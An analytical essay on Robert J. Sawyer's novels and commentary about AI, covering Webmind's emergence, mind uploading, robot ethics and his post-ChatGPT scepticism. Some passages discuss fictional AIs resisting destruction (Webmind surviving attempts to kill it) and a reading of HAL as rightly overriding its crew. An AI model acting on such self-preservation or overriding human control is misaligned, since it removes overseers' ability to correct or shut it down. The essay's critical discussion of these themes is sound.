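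Meanwhile, the scientist Gabriel Smythe has secretly made more copies of Jake and is putting these identical minds through different conditions because he wants to make psychology as exact as particle physics. Sawyer's own reason for writing about copied minds is very similar, though in the novel the experiments are a crime. Someone also transmits one of the copies to an alien planet by radio telescope. Canada treats uploads better than the United States does, but it still isn't liberal enough for some of the characters. The book ends with a colony of misfits on Mars.

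Kirkus Reviews found the courtroom battle tedious and histrionic. Publishers Weekly's review of *Mindscan* credits the book with plenty of philosophical speculation but few surprises. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the lovers, the androids Jake and Karen, as having transplanted themselves into new bodies. This misses the plot's central difficulty, which is that Immortex copies minds, so the original Jake still exists on the Moon and objects.

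### How Webmind wakes up

Webmind, the central character of the WWW trilogy, is an emergent mind. It arises from a system built for another purpose, without anyone designing or copying it.

Data travels over the internet in packets, each with a counter that limits how many times the network will pass it on. In the novels, faulty software has produced billions of packets whose counters never run out. Logos Con Carne's *Sawyer* (2022), an admiring review of the trilogy, explains that each time a stray packet passes through a node, a number attached to it flips between odd and even, so the packet can act as a one or a zero. Together the packets form a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules and can produce very complicated patterns.

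The scheme is ingenious but incomplete. The state of a packet that flips at every node depends only on its own journey, not on its neighbours as in a cellular automaton, so the ones and zeros have no obvious way to compute anything.

Sawyer (2009), in *Novel Synopsis*, sets out the awakening in *Wake* step by step:

1. The Chinese government kills 10,000 peasants to contain an outbreak of bird flu. To keep foreign reactions out, it cuts China off from the rest of the internet, and so cuts the barely conscious mind in two.
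2. Hackers make holes in the barrier. Each half detects something that is not itself, and from this comes the realisation that it exists. It also learns to count to three.
3. China restores the connection, and the halves merge into one mind that is fully self-aware and much cleverer.
4. The new mind finds the data stream of Caitlin Decter, a 15-year-old in Waterloo, Ontario, who has been blind from birth. An implant meant to give her sight has let her see the structure of the Web instead. Through her, the mind sees itself.
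5. Caitlin's implant begins to show her the physical world, and the mind watches too. When she looks in a mirror it sees her face for the first time, and it tries to send the image back to her.
6. Caitlin practises reading on a children's website. The mind thinks the lessons are for its benefit and echoes the words back.
7. She realises that something is there and starts to teach it deliberately, then leads it to a dictionary, Wikipedia and the free books of Project Gutenberg. It contacts her by instant messenger on her sixteenth birthday and names itself Webmind.

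Caitlin tracks Webmind's progress with Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory. In the form she uses, it shows roughly how far patterns extend across the symbols in a signal. The packets begin at the second order, and by the time Webmind has read Project Gutenberg, its score is 16.4, twice the human level. The test is a neat way to let a teenager discover a mind from data, but it measures only the complexity of a signal and can't show that anything is aware of sending it.

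Steps 2 and 3 draw heavily on the work of the psychologist Julian Jaynes. In *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976), Jaynes proposed that people were not conscious in the modern sense until about 3,000 years ago. Before then, he thought, one half of the brain gave orders and the other half heard them as the voices of gods. In his account, consciousness began when this arrangement broke down and the halves became a single mind. Caitlin reads the book in *Wake*, and Sawyer told the blog The Page 69 Test (2009) that the reunited Web parallels the reunited brain.

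But Caitlin doesn't fully accept Jaynes's theory. In an online review that Sawyer quotes in *Sawyer to present keynote at Julian Jaynes conference* (2009), she writes that self-awareness comes from realising "that there's someone other than you", and that she can't think of a way to test the theory. The plot supports her view, because Webmind first knows that it exists while it is still in two pieces. It becomes more intelligent when the pieces are reunited.

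Caitlin's other model is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and wrote about what her mind was like before her teacher, Annie Sullivan, gave her language. Caitlin teaches Webmind as Sullivan taught Keller. Keller's account explains the later steps of Webmind's awakening better than Jaynes's does, because Webmind needs a teacher before it can understand anything outside itself.

### Why Webmind is kind

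In the second book, *Watch*, a secret American agency called WATCH discovers Webmind. Government policy is to destroy any such mind at once, but nobody can switch this one off. Webmind introduces itself to humanity by getting rid of spam and announcing this in an email to everyone. In *Wonder*, the Pentagon recruits hackers to kill it, but it survives and helps bring about better medicine and world peace. In the epilogue, set billions of years later, humans have spread to the stars, but Webmind can't leave the network that produced it. It is the last mind on Earth, and the Sun is about to engulf the planet.

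Sawyer's main argument for this optimism is that a mind that appeared spontaneously, without evolving by natural selection, might be capable of real altruism. He told Philosophy Now that most human nastiness comes from natural selection, which rewards creatures that put their own survival and offspring first.

A mind without selfish drives might be indifferent rather than kind, which weakens the argument. Webmind also learns about the world from human books and websites, which are full of the attitudes that Sawyer blames on evolution.

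Webmind is also kind out of self-interest. It would die if people stopped maintaining the internet, and it has no creativity of its own, so it needs humans to keep existence interesting. This makes its kindness more believable but less altruistic.

Sawyer told *Lightspeed* that it would be foolish to think every artificial intelligence would be benign. But film and television had assumed that such machines would be malevolent, and he feared this could become a self-fulfilling prophecy if nobody offered a positive alternative. His own novel *Golden Fleece*, which features a homicidal computer, had been part of the tradition he was now arguing against.

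All three *WWW* books won the Aurora. Publishers Weekly called *Wake* one of Sawyer's strongest works, though Kara.Reviews regretted that a subplot about Hobo, a chimpanzee-bonobo hybrid who learns to paint portraits, is only loosely connected to Caitlin's story. Michel Basilières was harsher about *Wonder* in the National Post, complaining of "Sawyer's Pollyanna faith in the benefits of technology" and comparing parts of the book to propaganda. Logos Con Carne's reviewer wept with joy at the ending but admitted that Sawyer is heavy-handed in the third volume, which includes two speeches to assemblies.

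### The *Downloaded* books

*The Downloaded* begins in 2059, when two groups have their minds uploaded into a quantum computer in Waterloo. One group is astronauts preparing for the first voyage to another star, and the other is convicted murderers serving their sentences in a virtual prison. After a disaster, both groups have to return to physical life and work together to save the Earth.

The choice of a quantum computer suits Sawyer's long-standing interest in a theory by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff that consciousness depends on quantum effects in the brain. He is fond of the theory and has drawn on it in several novels, including *Mindscan* and *Wake*. Penrose also argues that computation alone can't produce consciousness, which would mean that Webmind couldn't be conscious. The uploads in Waterloo probably couldn't be either, since a quantum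 computer can solve some problems much faster than an ordinary one but can't compute anything an ordinary one couldn't compute eventually.

Jake Sullivan's problem returns in *The Downloaded 2: Ghosts in the Machine*. It seemed to have gone away in the first book, where the uploads go into the machine and come out again, much as travellers would. In the sequel, an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and Captain Letitia Garvey and her crew upload themselves again, along with a former convict named Roscoe Koudoulian. Inside the computer, the astronauts meet younger versions of themselves, and Roscoe meets someone he left for dead centuries earlier.

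The two Jakes in *Mindscan* fought over one man's life and property, but the continued existence of the younger astronauts, who are also copies, could destroy the last survivors of the human race. The older astronauts can't easily dismiss the copies as imitations, since they have been through the same machine themselves.

Sawyer (2026) quotes warm praise for the sequel on his blog, but much of it comes from people close to the book, such as Brendan Fraser, who narrates the audiobook, and Finnian Burnett, who shared a launch event with Sawyer. Rachel A. Rosen's endorsement is more persuasive because her novel *Blight* was competing with his for the Aurora.

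## What has he said about artificial intelligence outside his fiction?

Sawyer has commented on real artificial intelligence (AI) since 1991 in newspapers, talks and interviews, and once in the journal *Science*. He comments as an essayist and invited speaker; he has never worked as an AI researcher, and his degree is in radio and television. His list of engagements, *Sawyer Keynote Addresses*, includes the Canadian Conference on Intelligent Systems in 2002, a conference on the science of consciousness in 2010 and a symposium on AI and robotics in space in 2014. It also includes talks to land surveyors, insurers and school superintendents, so the invitations from scientists are better evidence of his skill as a speaker than of his technical authority.

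### The Three Laws and a government watchdog

In his essay *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, Sawyer (1991, revised 1994) wrote that Isaac Asimov's laws did not guide AI research. The laws require every robot in Asimov's stories to avoid harming humans, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. Readers of Sawyer's *Golden Fleece* had heard that modern AI research followed these laws, and they kept asking him how the book's computer could commit murder. Sawyer called the laws "cute suggestions" that had produced some interesting puzzle stories, and said that no existing robot had even the rudiments of them built in.

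Sawyer thought AI was arriving gradually, with no obvious moment at which to add rules like Asimov's. Asimov had assumed that intelligent machines would arrive fully formed, so that their makers could impose the same rules on all of them. Sawyer gave the example of Eliza, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its questions might reopen a user's old mental wounds, and nothing in its code prevented that. Most people would say Eliza was too primitive to need safeguards, but Sawyer asked who would then decide which later program does need them.

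He also doubted that the people paying for AI wanted safeguards. He argued that the tobacco, car and nuclear industries had all resisted them, and that the military was funding a lot of robotics research to find ways to harm people on the other side. But governments eventually forced safeguards on all three industries, so his examples also support regulation.

By about 1998 he was making that case himself. An advertisement aimed at broadcasters, Radio-TV Interview Report's *Will Computers Soon Make Humans Obsolete?*, offered him as a guest who could explain "why we need a government watchdog over attempts to create thinking machines". The advertisement is undated, but it calls him president of the SFWA, which places it around then. It doesn't give his reasons for wanting a watchdog.

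### The argument with A. K. Dewdney

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of text-scanning and voice-recognition technology, predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that computers would soon think and feel as people do, and that people would copy their minds into them. In *On Ray Kurzweil's The Age Of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Sawyer and A. K. Dewdney, a retired professor of computer science, debated the book for the *Ottawa Citizen*. Dewdney said it would make an attractive paperweight. Sawyer thought it brilliant but "too Pollyannish". A reviewer later made the same complaint about Sawyer's novel *Wonder*.

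Kurzweil had written that the ecological niche for intelligent life seems to have room for only one species, which is why our ancestors replaced the Neanderthals. Sawyer couldn't see why Kurzweil then expected humans and intelligent machines to live together peacefully. He said that if people could build machines that outthought them, the two would probably end up in conflict, and humans would lose.

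Both men thought Kurzweil had underestimated the difficulty of building such machines. Dewdney went further, saying that nobody had made any real progress in imitating human intelligence since SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1968 program. He granted that a computer might pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. But he thought people would soon recognize it as a machine, because without feelings it would seem not quite "all there". His argument looks weak now that chatbots keep up long conversations, whether or not they feel anything.

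Sawyer was more open to the idea that a machine could have real emotions. He said that to pass, it would have to appear indignant, warm, witty and sad, and if it showed those emotions, "who's to say it isn't really experiencing them?"

They also disagreed about whether science could ever explain consciousness. Sawyer agreed with Roger Penrose that human thought involves something ordinary computation can't reproduce. Dewdney suggested that consciousness might lie behind quantum events that no experiment can penetrate, and that such events might need a conscious observer before they take a definite form. Sawyer asked how the first consciousness could have arisen with nobody to observe it, and thought Dewdney's position led quickly to God. He believed people could duplicate anything in the real world once they understood it, though a conscious machine might need a completely different kind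 of computer.

He didn't want to be uploaded himself. He called virtual reality "air guitar writ large", and worried that astronomers hear no alien civilisations because those civilisations have all retreated into pleasant simulations. Kurzweil expected uploading to make everyone prosperous, but Sawyer noted that most people in the poorest countries didn't have telephones, so they would have to become prosperous before they could upload.

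### Robots as slaves and successors

Sawyer's 2002 talk *AI and Sci-Fi* surveyed how science fiction has imagined thinking machines. It was probably his keynote to the Canadian Conference on Intelligent Systems in Calgary that May. Much of it is entertaining film criticism, but it also contains his main argument about where AI will come from.

He began with slavery. Karel Čapek took the word "robot" from the Czech for forced labour, and Sawyer argued that audiences have accepted robots as slaves ever since without noticing. In *Star Wars*, the virtuous Luke Skywalker buys two thinking, feeling beings from traders who fit robots with bolts to stop them escaping. (Sawyer says Luke fits the bolts, but in the film the traders do it before the sale.) A bartender refuses to serve the robots, in words Black Americans had recently heard in the South. None of the heroes object, and the robots get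 no medals at the end. In Asimov's "Robot Dreams" (1986), a robot dreams that it is a man telling the humans to let its people go, and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin immediately destroys it.

Sawyer then offered his own reading of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the monoliths are AIs that replaced their makers millions of years ago. They taught apes to use tools so that the apes' descendants would one day build more AIs, and they want to meet HAL. In this reading, HAL is therefore right to think the mission is too important to leave to humans. When the astronaut Dave Bowman arrives instead, the monoliths don't know what to do with him, so they keep him in a hotel room until he dies. The reading is ingenious, but it leaves out the film's last scene, in which Bowman is reborn as a child floating above the Earth.

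Sawyer agreed with the premise of Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1963), in which the world's telephone network becomes conscious because it has more connections than a brain. He argued from human prehistory, saying that people had modern brains 100,000 years ago but that art, jewellery and grave goods appeared suddenly about 60,000 years later. He took this as proof that intelligence and consciousness had emerged by themselves in brains that had evolved for other purposes, and he thought the same could happen in a machine. If so, the first true AI would appear unplanned and without built-in safeguards.

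The comparison is weak because natural selection had shaped those brains over millions of years to help their owners cope with the world and with one another, and nothing similar had shaped the telephone network. In the same talk, Sawyer endorsed Penrose's view that no machine based on today's computers can have true consciousness, which is hard to reconcile with Clarke's conscious telephones.

He was more cheerful about technology in general. In August 2003 he told Stephen Humphrey of the magazine *Strange Horizons* that the world gets better every year, almost always because of science. When Humphrey mentioned in passing that Sawyer was worried about AI, Sawyer didn't contradict him. He also warned against "unbridled and profit-oriented exploitation of any new technology". He liked that the Human Genome Project had set aside, by his recollection, about 3% of its budget for social and ethical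 questions, whereas the Manhattan Project had spent nothing on them.

### "Robot Ethics"

*Science* commissioned an editorial from Sawyer for its issue of 16 November 2007. *Robot Ethics* (Sawyer, 2007) opens with the MQ-5B/C, an unmanned aircraft whose operators had used it on 1 September to find and bomb two people who seemed to be planting explosives near Qayyarah, Iraq. Sawyer called the drone a "quasi-robot" because people still controlled it. He wrote that as robots become more autonomous and gain the power to kill independently, we need to consider how to govern them and how much freedom to allow them. The question had also become pressing because robots were now household goods, and some looked and moved like people.

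Sawyer used the work of two writers to show how rules for robots can fail. Most of Asimov's robot stories are about the Three Laws failing to equip robots for real situations. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the robots have a simpler instruction, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They follow it so thoroughly that they forbid humans almost every activity, in case somebody gets hurt. Sawyer concluded that all attempts to control complex robots with coded rules "may be misguided", because a machine will carry out its programmed logic even when nobody wants the results.

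Governments were trying to set ethical rules for robots anyway. South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy had established a Robot Ethics Charter that year because it expected intelligent service robots to become part of daily life. The European Robotics Research Network was planning guidelines on safety, security, privacy, traceability and identifiability. Japan, which expected robots to look after its ageing population, had also issued policies. The United States had done nothing similar, and Sawyer suspected this was because so many American robots were built for the military. He expected American courts to settle the most interesting questions instead. A Michigan jury had already awarded $10 million to the family of the first person killed by a robot, who died in an accident in 1979.

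Stories are poor evidence that rules fail, because a writer needs something to go wrong. Sawyer also treated the new guidelines as versions of Asimov's laws, but some of them were quite different. A requirement that a robot be traceable, for example, applies to its manufacturer and can work even if the robot understands nothing about ethics.

Sawyer ended the editorial by saying he hoped humans and robots would share the world as equals, and he looked forward to the day when they might live happily ever after. He mentioned the robot detective in Asimov's *The Caves of Steel*, who is a full partner to a human policeman, and Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" (1938), in which a man marries a robot. "Helen O'Loy" is an odd model of equality, since Helen is a household robot that her husband helped to modify, and she asks to be destroyed when he dies.

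### Peter Watts's reply

Peter Watts, another Canadian science-fiction novelist, thought the whole discussion rested on a mistake. *In Praise of Slavery* (Watts, 2007) called the editorial "fairly decent" but added that Sawyer's visibility sometimes exceeded his expertise. Watts thought the ethical charters assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine will become self-aware, then want rights, and rebel if it doesn't get them. He saw no reason why intelligence or self-awareness should lead to wanting anything. Animals care about staying alive because natural selection eliminated the ones that didn't. A machine that hadn't evolved this way could be brilliant, even conscious, and still not mind being switched off.

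He borrowed Jeremy Bentham's test, which asks whether a being can suffer rather than whether it can think. He argued that people can use intelligent machines as they like with a clear conscience if engineers avoid building in fear and pain. One of his readers objected that it would be sensible to give a robot pain, since pain makes animals withdraw quickly from danger. Watts answered that an instruction to withdraw above a certain temperature would do the same job without causing pain.

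Watts saw one danger, which was that engineers who copied a rat's brain might also copy its drives. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman was designing robots whose control systems imitated the structure of mammalian brains.

This matters more for Sawyer's fiction than for his editorial. By Watts's argument, Webmind would have no stake in its own freedom, but Jake Sullivan's android in *Mindscan* would, because its mind is a copy of an evolved human one. Sawyer agreed with Watts that selfishness comes from natural selection, but concluded more optimistically that a machine without that inheritance could make a good companion. Neither of them could show how a real machine would behave.

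### Minsky and the case for friendly machines

Sawyer's home page advertises the WWW trilogy with a line from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research: "Lately, I've been inspired by ideas from Robert J. Sawyer." The page gives no source or date, and the remark doesn't mention the trilogy. Sawyer (2008), in *Visiting MIT and Marvin Minsky*, describes a three-hour tour and lunch with Minsky and two students that July. Minsky had also told Discover magazine that science fiction was about the only thing he read, though he didn't name Sawyer. Minsky may well have made the remark, but without its original context we can't tell which ideas he meant or whether they affected his research.

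Sawyer gave the fullest version of his optimistic argument at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, in an interview with the journalist Johnny Bliss (*An Interview with Robert J Sawyer (Starmus)*, 2016). He said that science fiction usually has AI wipe us out (*The Terminator*), subjugate us (*The Matrix*) or absorb us (*Star Trek*'s Borg). He thought writers had projected our own evolved greed onto machines, which is also why he had made Webmind kind. He argued that an AI that emerged spontaneously would have no reason to think it was mortal or had to fight for resources. It would live in an "economy of abundance", because anyone who wants a document can have a copy without taking it from anyone else.

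But a machine also needs electricity and hardware, which nobody can copy for free. Sawyer himself added the condition that the AI must keep getting power and resources. An AI that wanted to continue might therefore have something to compete for.

The Machine Intelligence Foundation for Rights and Ethics, a non-profit in Washington State, liked Sawyer's optimism and gave the WWW trilogy its 2021 Media Award, which he announced on 19 April 2022. (The press release that File 770 reprinted calls it "this year's" award, so sources may give either year.) The public made nominations and a committee chose the winner. According to Locus' *Sawyer Wins MIFRE Media Award* (2022), the foundation hopes to influence researchers and the public by encouraging fiction in which humans and conscious machines live together in mutual respect. Because the foundation was rewarding the future it campaigns for, the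 award is little evidence that Webmind is plausible. Sawyer said he had wanted to write a "win-win version" in which humanity keeps its liberty, individuality and dignity.

That year he also gave a two-part interview to the podcast Artificial Intelligence and You. One topic was philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. A conscious machine and a zombie would pass all the same tests, so it is hard to tell whether an AI is conscious. In the second part he discussed the transfer of consciousness, the idea that our world is a simulation, and what AI developers should learn from science fiction.

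### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the next year Sawyer sounded very different. In *Author Omnibus*, a collection of novelists' written answers in Daily Dragon, the Dragon Con convention's newspaper, he refused to let AI tools "anywhere near my creative work". He writes on WordStar, a word processor last updated about 30 years earlier, and he had turned down a half-price upgrade to the paid version of Grammarly, a grammar checker, because it rewrote people's sentences.

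Sawyer said that AI could already produce a passable imitation of one of his novels. He thought readers would soon order books to their exact taste, perhaps with his scientific research, Jane Austen's style and their own politics, and have them two minutes later. He expected this to end the possibility of making a living by writing fiction. He based the forecast on computing power doubling every 18 months. That rate alone isn't enough to predict when the books will be good, though some readers may accept a passable imitation without waiting for a better one.

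Sawyer made his most detailed criticism of the AI industry in a January 2025 telephone conversation with Jorah Kai, a Canadian writer living in China. *2025 Futurism with Sci‑Fi's Scion* (Kai and Sawyer, 2025) is an edited account of that conversation. Although they share the byline, Kai narrates the article in the first person, paraphrases some of Sawyer's answers and arranges the rest by theme.

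Sawyer asked why anyone was building general AI, meaning a system that could take over all human intellectual work. He said no species had ever "willingly created something that could usurp it", and that the dinosaurs hadn't voted to make way for the mammals. He saw no reason to do it except short-term profit, and said that OpenAI had begun as an altruistic, open-source project, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was now one of the richest men on the planet. He exaggerated Altman's wealth. Altman was a billionaire, but far down the rich lists, and most of his known fortune came from investments outside OpenAI. The company's move away from its original promises is better evidence for Sawyer's suspicion about profit.

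Kai asked whether a benevolent AI might govern better than politicians who put corporations first. Sawyer called it absurd to hand government to a black box. He said nobody can trace how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers can now trace some of the steps, so he overstated the point. His objection still matters because a citizen who loses a benefit or a court case needs a reason that somebody can check, and someone to hold responsible if it is wrong.

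Sawyer said that publishers and film studios were receiving large amounts of AI-written work, and that an editor couldn't tell from the first paragraph that its author had never loved anyone or watched a parent die. He wanted the industry to make writers and directors as famous as actors, so that audiences would value the human being behind the work. He thought machines should do the jobs nobody enjoys. Nobody complains that a dishwasher has taken away the fun of washing dishes, he said, and the time it saves can go to poetry or children.

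Sawyer also said that "uploading" is the wrong word for copying, since the original remains, as the two Jakes in *Mindscan* find out. He argued that the copy can have the full right to be you only if you are eliminated. In 1999 he said that after uploading "you're still you", although he also asked what would happen to the original. In 2016 he proposed that the original sign a document transferring its legal identity to the copy, but by 2025 he no longer thought such a document was enough.

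He told Kai he was working on a book called *Cassandra Dreaming*, named after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. He said science-fiction writers had been warning about self-aware machines for nearly a century, and Altman had decided to build them anyway. The book isn't among the novels he has published.

### Did he change his mind?

In a 2007 editorial, Sawyer hoped that humans and robots would one day live as equals, but in a 2025 interview he saw no good reason to build a general AI. The views differ partly because the editorial was about how people should govern and treat robots once they exist, while the interview was about which companies were building them and why. It is consistent to look forward to living with intelligent machines and still not trust OpenAI to make them.

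Sawyer's distrust of the people who build AI also long predates ChatGPT. In 1991 he wrote that businesses don't care about safeguards, and in 1999 he expected humans to lose a conflict with intelligent machines. His hopeful statements, from 2007 to 2022, came between two periods of worry. His main reason for optimism, an argument he gave in 2016, applied only to an AI that emerged spontaneously, as he had predicted in 2002 that the first one would. It doesn't cover the AIs that companies built on purpose and trained on human writing.

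Sawyer changed his mind about science fiction's warnings. In 2016, and again in April 2022, he complained that the genre kept imagining hostile machines, and said their hostility was a projection of our own nature. In 2025 he cited the same tradition as a warning that Altman should have heeded. The change came between April 2022 and his answers to the *Daily Dragon* in 2023, when AI had begun to threaten his own profession.

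Sawyer reprinted his earlier pieces "AI and Sci-Fi" and "Robot Ethics" in *Sawyer on Science Fiction*, a 225,000-word collection published in August 2026, along with a 2017 column on the laws of robotics. He doesn't seem to have said anything new on the subject during his book tour that May. The collection also includes a 2019 column titled "Nick Bostrom Can Suck My Philip K. Dick". Bostrom is a philosopher best known for warning about superintelligent AI, but the column isn't about that. Amazing Stories' *CLUBHOUSE* (2026) describes it as a grim account of how academics take all the credit for an idea by leaving out whoever had it first.
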